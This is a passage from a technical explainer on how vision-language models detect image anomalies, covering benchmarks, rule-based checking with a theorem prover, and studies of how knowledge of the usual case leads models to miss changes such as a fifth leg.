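where $P$ is the share of reported anomalies that match an annotation and $R$ is the share of annotated anomalies that the model found. GPT-4o scored 51.1%, GPT-5 40.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 18.1%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, improved from 37.8% to 50.1% after training on half of the collection.

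GPT-4o probably leads partly because it helped annotate the images. The annotators only accepted or rejected its suggestions, so a model that finds a third eye GPT-4o overlooked loses points for a correct answer. The main task also includes only generated pictures from the annotated collection, so it doesn't measure how often a model would find fault with an ordinary photograph.

*CAVE* uses 361 real photographs and screenshots from four Reddit forums about odd, irritating or unsafe situations, and 52 of them are normal. Five crowd workers judged each image and described anything anomalous. Experts then checked and consolidated their answers and marked the location of each of the 334 anomalies. The models had to describe the anomalies, locate them, explain why they were anomalous and suggest how they might have come about.

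Of the eight models tested, GPT-4o was best at describing the anomalies, with an F1 score of 51.2%, or 56.6% when the prompt led it through several steps of reasoning. It did better on anomalies that people found surprising and easy to notice. Locating anomalies was much harder. Even when GPT-4o was given the correct description, only 22% of the boxes it drew had an overlap score of at least 0.10 with the correct box, where 1 is a perfect match.

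When told what the anomaly was, however, every model explained it correctly more than 80% of the time. The gap was especially large for missing objects, with 28% for detection and 95% for explanation. The models therefore seem to have much of the necessary knowledge but often fail to apply it to the image.

The models also reported anomalies that weren't there. In a manual analysis of GPT-4o's false reports, 44% came from perception errors, 49% from reasoning errors and 7% from both. In one image, it reported a missing chair although every place had one. Another model flagged a star next to the "1" on a lift's control panel, a common way of marking the ground floor.

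The published results for AnomReason and CAVE come from models released in 2024 and 2025. *LADBench* (Kondapalli, Radovanovic and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models on more than 1,000 generated pictures, such as a dolphin with gills and a mailbox in the middle of a road. Each model first received the picture without any text. If its response didn't mention the anomaly, the next prompt said that something was wrong, and a third gave a hint about the category. Mentioning the anomaly earned full credit on the first attempt, two thirds on the second and one third on the third. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 70.1%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 67.3% and GPT-5 at 67.2%.

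These scores don't count false alarms, which Kondapalli and colleagues measured separately on about 100 ordinary phone photographs. The table shows both results. For anomalies, the "after the warning" column includes those already found on the first attempt and is calculated from the success rates of the separate attempts.

| Model | Anomalies found, no text | Anomalies found after the warning | False alarms, no text | False alarms after the warning |
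| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | 78% | 1% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 73% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54% | 69% | 3% | 80% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 29% | 64% | 0% | 54% |

Telling a model that something is wrong works much like lowering a detector's threshold. When told this, GPT-5 found many more anomalies but also flagged nine out of ten ordinary photographs. A milder prompt, which suggested a possible anomaly and asked the model to look closely, reduced GPT-5's false alarm rate to 1%, but Gemini 3 Flash's was still 56%. A developer would therefore have to test each prompt with each model, on both normal and anomalous images. The ordinary photographs were mostly landscapes and natural scenes, so the rates could be quite different for crowded streets or portraits.

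None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, and newer ones may do considerably better. Difficulty also varies with the kind of anomaly. According to *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), commercial models such as GPT-4.1 outperform open ones on every kind tested but still struggle with objects that have the wrong attributes, function or state.

### Checking an image against written rules

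A model can't tell from general knowledge that a particular bag should contain one long screw and one short one. A developer can write such rules or let a model derive them from a normal example.

LogicAD does this for industrial inspection (Jin, Feng and colleagues, 2025, in *LogicAD*). A VLM answers detailed questions about the image and about enlarged regions of it. It does so three times, and a filter discards descriptions that differ too much from the others. A language model then converts the description into a standard format. In one version, the anomaly score is

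$$s = 1 - \langle \hat{e}_n, \hat{e}_q \rangle$$

where $\hat{e}_n$ and $\hat{e}_q$ are normalised embeddings of the descriptions of a normal image and the new one.

The other version turns the description into logical statements. Suppose a breakfast box should have either an apple or a nectarine on the left, but not both. The rule is

$$(\text{left}(\text{apple},1) \land \text{left}(\text{nectarine},0)) \lor (\text{left}(\text{nectarine},1) \land \text{left}(\text{apple},0))$$

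If the new image shows one of each, its description becomes $\text{left}(\text{apple},1)$ and $\text{left}(\text{nectarine},1)$. Prover9, a program that searches for logical proofs, then checks whether the rules contradict the description:

$$\Gamma \models \neg \Sigma_0$$

Here $\Gamma$ contains the rules and $\Sigma_0$ the description. If the contradiction follows, the image is anomalous.

The proof needs some assumptions that people usually leave unstated. In formal logic, "there is one apple" doesn't rule out "there are no apples" without a rule that each kind of object has only one count. We would need the same rule to show that a face with three eyes doesn't have two. Further rules treat "tangerine" and "mandarin" as the same thing, forbid objects that aren't in the normal description, and set the count of any expected object missing from the new description to zero.

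To explain its verdict, LogicAD looks for a smallest set of statements that contradicts the rules. In the example, this set contains both the apple and the nectarine, because either one alone would be acceptable. The contradiction is a precise form of semantic incoherence because the rules forbid only the combination.

With a single normal image per category, the embedding version reached an AUROC of 86.0% on the logical anomalies in MVTec LOCO. That matches the result Jin and colleagues give for GCAD, which learns from all the normal images, though the best component models reportedly reach about 96%. The theorem prover gives only yes-or-no verdicts, but it provides an explanation and needs no threshold. Its F1 score was 83.3%, compared with 83.7% for the embeddings at their best threshold.

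The method still depends on the VLM's accuracy. Replacing GPT-4o with an older open model, LLaVA 1.5, reduced the AUROC to 73.3%. Jin and colleagues also found that GPT-4o counted varied objects well but became much less accurate as the number of identical ones increased. Enlarging regions of the image and writing questions for each product both help with counting. But someone has to know what to ask, because a question about a cable's position won't reveal that its colour is wrong.

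Fučka and Skočaj (2025), in *Detekcija Logičnih Anomalij z Uporabo Velikih Jezikovnih Modelov*, gave a VLM a written list of rules and one test image, with no normal images, and asked whether the test image complied. On MVTec LOCO, GPT-4o reached an average AUROC of 64.7%, or 69.8% when it first described the image by answering questions about the product. Since it had the rules in writing, most of its errors probably came from misperceiving the image or misapplying the rules. On pushpins, it reached only 59.0%, compared with 98.1% for LogicAD, which also used GPT-4o but enlarged parts of the image and had a normal example for comparison.

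On another dataset, CAD-SD, the same approach reached an AUROC of 99.4%, compared with 85.7% without the description step. The anomalies there are screws with two heads or none, a close industrial counterpart to a face with three eyes. However, the prompt included questions about whether the screw had a head and whether it had two. A prompt for monitoring faces could likewise include a question about the number of eyes, although VLMs often miscount altered parts even when asked directly. It would also need a question for every other part that might be wrong, and the model's general knowledge was supposed to make such a list unnecessary.

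### Invented reasons and local norms

Written rules can settle questions that normal examples leave open, such as whether an eyepatch is forbidden or merely rare. If a rule changes, a developer can edit the text instead of collecting new images and retraining the detector.

A written reason also gives an operator something to check, unlike a bare anomaly score. But the reason may be wrong or may have little to do with how the model reached its verdict. The small model trained on AnomReason flagged a blue tennis court in front of a green wall, on the grounds that adjacent surfaces normally have consistent colours. Blue courts with green surroundings are common, yet *Semantic Visual Anomaly Detection and Reasoning in AI-Generated Images* presents this as a correct detection. The model also gave an identical reason, about how loosely players hold a racket, for two different anomalies in the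 same picture.

Elhafsi and colleagues found similar problems in their driving monitor. Its reasons often closely followed those in the worked example, and in two cases, listing the same objects in a different order reversed the verdict. A theorem prover avoids this second problem because its conclusion must follow from the statements it receives. But if the VLM reports two eyes instead of three, the prover will correctly find no contradiction, even though the description is false.

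What counts as normal also differs between places, and a model's general knowledge mostly reflects what was common in its training data. *CAVE* identifies four anomalies in its collection that may seem anomalous only from a Western point of view, and GPT-4o flagged all four. Four cases are too few to measure a bias, but the same problem could arise in any specialised setting. In a workshop that makes three-eyed masks for a film, a mask with two eyes is the anomaly. A patch memory trained on the workshop's masks would at least not flag the third eye. A VLM might flag every correct mask unless the prompt explained what the workshop makes, and even then it would have to give the prompt more weight than what it had learned about faces.

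## When knowledge of the normal case hides the anomaly

The knowledge a detector needs to recognise an anomaly can also make it miss one. For example, a VLM that has learned dogs have four legs may report four when a photograph shows five. Its strong knowledge of the normal case replaces what is in the image, which is nearly the opposite of an autoencoder copying a third eye.

### Why four is the better guess

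Bayes' rule shows how this can happen without any faulty reasoning. Let $E$ be the evidence that a vision system extracts from the photograph. The odds of five legs against four are then

$$\frac{P(5 \mid E)}{P(4 \mid E)} = \frac{P(5)}{P(4)} \times \frac{P(E \mid 5)}{P(E \mid 4)}$$

Suppose that photographs of five-legged dogs are a million times rarer than those of four-legged ones, and that the evidence is 1,000 times more likely if the dog has five legs. The odds of five are then 1 to 1,000, so a system designed to give the most probable answer should report four, and it will almost always be right.

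An anomaly detector should instead report that the evidence conflicts with the usual count. This photograph differs from ordinary ones because it raises the odds of five legs by a factor of 1,000, or about 10 bits. By the same argument as for misplaced patches, a threshold of 1,000 to 1 flags at most 0.1% of normal dogs. The most probable answer, however, changes only when the evidence exceeds a million to one.

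A system can report a conflict without concluding that the dog has five legs. If only one dog in a million has a fifth leg, this threshold could produce about 1,000 false alarms for each real anomaly. But the prior odds depend on where the photographs come from. If someone has added a leg to one photograph in 100, the same evidence makes five legs about 10 times as likely as four.

People know that dogs have four legs but can still count five when a photograph shows a dog with five, presumably because a clear photograph gives them far stronger evidence than 1,000 to 1. A VLM that reports four might extract only weak evidence from the image, or give good evidence too little weight. It might also recognise the dog and recall the usual number without counting.

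### A fifth leg and a fourth stripe

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Their benchmark, VLMBias, consists mostly of familiar subjects with a small alteration, such as a puma with five legs, an Adidas-like logo with four stripes or a chessboard with an extra row. They first checked whether the models could recognise the unaltered subjects and give their usual counts, and all five answered every question correctly.

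On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the usual case. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was only 2.1%. The overall average slightly overstates the models' ability, because one of the seven categories consists of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where the models scored 50.9% and guessing gives 50%. The average of the other six categories is 11.4%.

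One of those six doesn't depend on knowledge of the world. It shows grids of circles or tally marks in which one cell breaks the pattern, and the models had to count the marks in that cell. They were right 22.4% of the time and gave the number that would fit the pattern 43.5% of the time. So expectations can also come from the rest of the image, which is a risk for detectors that use context.

Poor counting can't be the whole explanation. When Vo and colleagues asked whether an altered subject was the normal version, for example "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models answered only 25.1% of the questions correctly, about half the rate expected from guessing.

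Removing the background raised average counting accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and reduced the share of answers that matched the usual case from 75.7% to 35.1%. The background therefore seems to trigger much of the bias. But other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%, so nearly half of the answers that stopped matching the usual case were still wrong.

Several findings suggest that the models often didn't examine the image closely. The model o3 used no reasoning tokens on 36% of the questions. When o4-mini could crop and enlarge images with code, it did so for only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by two points. Asking models to double-check their answers helped only slightly. However, people working under time limits scored between about 45% and 96%, so parts of the benchmark are hard for humans too.

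### 554 pairs of images

To separate bias from difficulty with counting, researchers should use small numbers and check that people find the test easy. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built such a test from 554 pairs of generated images. One image in each pair shows a subject with its usual number of some part, and the other shows the same subject with a different number, such as a parrot with two legs and a parrot with four. The pairs cover 379 subjects, including animals, buildings, flags and food. The models chose among four answers: the true count, the usual count and two others.

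The researchers tested 16 VLMs. Fourteen were open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with up to 32 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers turned reasoning off in the main test and limited answers to 128 tokens. Stronger models were available by autumn 2026, so the results don't show the best VLMs could do.

Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary images to 49.5% on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but its accuracy fell to 47.5% on altered ones. The best open model, Gemma 4 31B, reached 64.6% on altered images. High accuracy on ordinary images therefore doesn't show that a model counts what is there. On altered images, 77% of errors matched the usual count, compared with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options.

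People scored 98.9% on ordinary images and 97.5% on altered ones. These figures are for the majority answer of 25 people, so a single person would probably make more mistakes. The participants had also passed a trial in which six of the ten images were altered, so they knew to expect odd counts. But neither advantage seems large enough to explain a 48-point gap.

The models missed removals much more often than additions. They gave the usual count 64% to 67% of the time when the edit removed parts, compared with 22% to 36% when it added parts. A third eye should therefore be easier for them to detect than a missing eye. Accuracy on altered images was also much lower for insects and similar creatures (20%) than for houses and other buildings (82%), and it fell as the true count rose, from 69% for two parts to 20% for seven or more.

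The rise from 2% on animal legs in VLMBias to 49.5% on CounterCount doesn't measure progress, because CounterCount includes more obvious changes, such as a giraffe with five heads, whereas VLMBias adds a single leg. The two studies also found different effects of model size. Larger models did better on altered images in most of the open families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, but Vo and colleagues found that larger models tended to do worse in two older families.

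### Whether the evidence is missing or unused

Alzahrani and colleagues tried four ways to make the models rely more on the image. The table shows the average change on altered images, in percentage points.

| Change | Models tested | Accuracy | Answers with the usual count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning that some images are altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Blurring everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
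| Turning on reasoning | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Strengthening attention to the altered parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

All four changes helped, but none closed more than about a tenth of the gap between ordinary and altered images. If the warning raised the prior odds of five legs from one in a million to one in ten, a system that correctly weighed evidence favoring five legs by 1,000 to 1 would switch its answer from four to five, with odds of 100 to 1. Most of the VLMs' wrong answers didn't change, which suggests either that the evidence they used was much weaker or that they weren't weighing it in this way.

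Naming the subject in the question doesn't seem to trigger the usual count. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" had almost no effect, so the models must have recognised the subject from the image. The gain from blurring fits this explanation, although a leg or feather that stays sharp can still reveal the animal.

A VLM's vision encoder, the network that turns images into input for the language model, can record the right count even when the VLM's answer is wrong. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features from VLMs' vision encoders, and it identified the number of legs with 95.3% accuracy. The classifier probably learned from labelled examples, so its accuracy doesn't show that the rest of the model can easily use the count. But much of the information is lost or goes unused after the vision encoder.

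To find where this happens, Alzahrani and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention from the final token to the altered parts was 35.2% higher when the model answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly. For Gemma 3 4B, the difference was 19.6%. This correlation doesn't establish that greater attention caused the correct answers, because images with larger or clearer parts might both attract more attention and be easier to count.

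They therefore increased the attention directly. In selected attention heads, the components that compute these weights, they added $\log \alpha$ to the attention score of each token in the altered region:

$$\tilde{z}_j = z_j + \log \alpha$$

This multiplies the token's weight by $\alpha$ before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. If the altered legs receive 10% of the attention and $\alpha = 3$, their share becomes $0.3/(0.3+0.9)$, or 25%. In some versions, the heads also gave no attention to the rest of the image.

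Accuracy rose in all 14 open models, which supports the view that they had evidence they weren't using. But the average gain was only 3.3 points, even though the researchers knew where the altered parts were and reported the best of 12 settings for each model. Too little attention at this stage therefore seems to explain only a small part of the failure.

### What is here and what is usual

Experiments on colour show the opposite bias. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five small VLMs images of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. The models named the colour in the image correctly at least 86% of the time. When asked what colour the object usually is, they were right only 18% to 56% of the time, mostly because they gave the colour in the image.

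To find the cause, the researchers ran each model on the same image with both questions and copied one component's output from one run to the other. If the answer changed, that component helped the model choose between the image and its knowledge. Only 2.5% to 4.8% of the attention heads had a strong effect. Switching off the heads that promoted the choice changed 68% to 96% of the answers based on knowledge, but at most 7.5% of those based on the image. The models therefore seem to give the visible colour by default and need a few specific heads to give the usual one.

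This asymmetry was less clear when the researchers selected heads by changing the image instead of the question. Switching off those heads changed up to 40.6% of the image-based answers. The main pattern reappeared in a test with other kinds of oddity, such as a snowplough clearing sand, but that test had only 17 to 33 usable images per model.

These results don't necessarily contradict those on counting. A blue strawberry's colour is clearly visible over its whole surface, whereas a fifth leg may be thin and partly hidden among the others. The researchers also analysed only cases where the model had answered both questions correctly, so their experiment explains how a model switches between the two answers when the question requires it, but not why it fails to see a fifth leg.

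A developer could build a detector by asking a VLM what the image shows and what is usual, then flagging the image if the answers differ. But if the visible colour influences the answer about the usual colour, the model may say "blue" twice. When the question is about legs, knowledge of the usual number may influence the answer about the image, and the model may say "four" twice. In both cases, the detector would miss the anomaly. Asking about the usual case without showing the image should solve the first problem, but not the second.

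### Examples that favour counting over recall

Showing a model solved examples in the prompt has produced larger gains. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five tasks: counting animal legs, naming colours, naming shapes, judging directions and judging spatial relations. Each prompt contained up to 32 example images with correct answers. As far as possible, the examples were split evenly between ordinary and altered images and among the possible answers, so copying the most common answer wouldn't help.

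With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model (235 billion parameters) gained 27.2 points on altered images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. If the examples had taught only the answer format, the gains should have been about equal for both kinds of image. Smaller models gained less, and their gains were less specific to altered images.

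Wang and colleagues explain this with a model that has several ways of answering:

$$p(A \mid I, Q, \mathcal{D}) = \sum_{s} p(A \mid I, Q, s)\, p(s \mid I, Q, \mathcal{D})$$

where $A$ is the answer, $I$ the image, $Q$ the question, $\mathcal{D}$ the examples and $s$ a way of answering, such as counting legs or recalling the usual number. The examples make counting more likely without making the model better at it.

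Suppose a model counts 40% of the time and recalls 60% of the time, and its counts are right 90% of the time. Suppose also that recall is always right for ordinary images and always wrong for altered ones. The model then gets 36% of altered images and 96% of ordinary ones right. If the examples make it count 70% of the time, these figures become 63% and 93%. But if its counts are right only half the time, the same change raises accuracy on altered images only from 20% to 35%, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images from 80% to 65%.

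The results for counting legs follow this pattern. The 235-billion-parameter model gained 29.4 points on altered images but lost 6.3 on ordinary ones. The gains were smaller for animals with four or five legs, which are harder to count. On drawings of 8 to 16 simple shapes, which have no usual number, the examples didn't reliably help and sometimes made the counts worse.

The drop in accuracy on ordinary images matters more for a detector than for a benchmark, because most images a detector receives are normal. At these rates, the examples improve overall accuracy on leg counts only if more than about 18% of images are altered. A developer might accept the drop if missed anomalies have serious consequences, but should expect more false alarms.

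Wang and colleagues also found that examples shifted the models' attention from parts of the image that identify the animal to parts that show its legs. In a more direct test, they gave the models no examples and hid the image tokens associated with the animal's identity. Accuracy on leg counts rose from 40.9% to 58.8% for Gemma 4 31B and by 14.2 points for Qwen3-VL 32B. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen tokens worked less well. This suggests that recognising the animal causes some of the errors, and it is stronger evidence than a correlation with attention.

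Vo and colleagues, however, report that examples of altered images, such as pumas with five legs, didn't help. Some reasoning models questioned whether the examples were valid. The two studies used different models and different sets of examples, so it is unclear which difference matters. A few examples may also not be enough, since the larger models in Wang and colleagues' study kept improving up to 32 examples.

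### A second image or a closer look

Comparing an altered image with the original should make the change easier to notice. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether VLMs can make such comparisons. Its benchmark, PriVE-Bench, covers missing parts, counts, fashion logos, everyday objects and brain scans. In the altered scans, the tumour comes from a different type of MRI image than the tissue around it. The models received the altered image alone, with the original, or with a crop or enlargement of the relevant region.

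The table gives results for five of the eight models, averaged over the five categories. The last two columns show percentage-point changes in accuracy on altered images. The last column uses whichever close-up worked better for each model.

| Model | Original images | Altered images | With the original | With a close-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | +7.8 | +4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | +0.7 | +11.8 |
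| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | +9.5 | −2.2 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1% | 37.5% | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 30.5% | +11.4 | −0.7 |

Seeing both images helped seven of the eight models, but even GPT-5 reached only about 55%. Close-ups helped the two closed models but had little effect on the open ones or made them worse. For counting, even the better kind of close-up reduced average accuracy by 3.1 points. Enlarging part of an animal may separate one leg from the others and make the legs harder to count.

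PriVE-Bench is a deliberately hard test because its prompts mention the usual fact before asking the question, so a model might do better with a neutral prompt. On the other hand, Sun and colleagues knew which region was altered when they chose the close-ups. A detector that had to choose its own would sometimes enlarge the wrong part.

### When nobody points out the leg

In these tests, the question names the part to examine, as in "How many legs does this animal have?" An anomaly detector isn't told which part to check. AnomReason and CAVE did require models to find anomalies themselves, and even the best models had only moderate success.

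Detecting an anomaly is easier than counting in one respect, because any answer other than the usual count can raise an alarm, even a wrong one. In CounterCount, the models gave the usual count for 39.1% of altered images, so a detector based on their answers would catch the other 60.9%. It would also wrongly flag the 8.4% of ordinary images where the models miscounted. Treated as yes-or-no verdicts, these answers have an AUROC of about 76%, provided that someone asks the models about the right part.

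A detector could use many questions to cover every part, but each question adds another chance of a false alarm. If the error rate is 8.4% per question and errors are independent, 20 questions per image would produce at least one false alarm on 83% of normal images. Lowering that share to 5% would require 99.7% accuracy on questions about normal parts.

The model's probabilities might give a better score than its answers. Asked to count the legs in photographs of a four-legged dog and a five-legged dog, a VLM could answer "four" both times but give "five" a probability of one in a million for the first and one in a thousand for the second. Comparing each probability with the one the model gives without the image would reveal the conflict in the second photograph. VLMBias and CounterCount grade only the final answers, so their low accuracies don't rule out such a score. But the score could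 work only if evidence of the fifth leg reached the model's output, and it would still need a question about legs.
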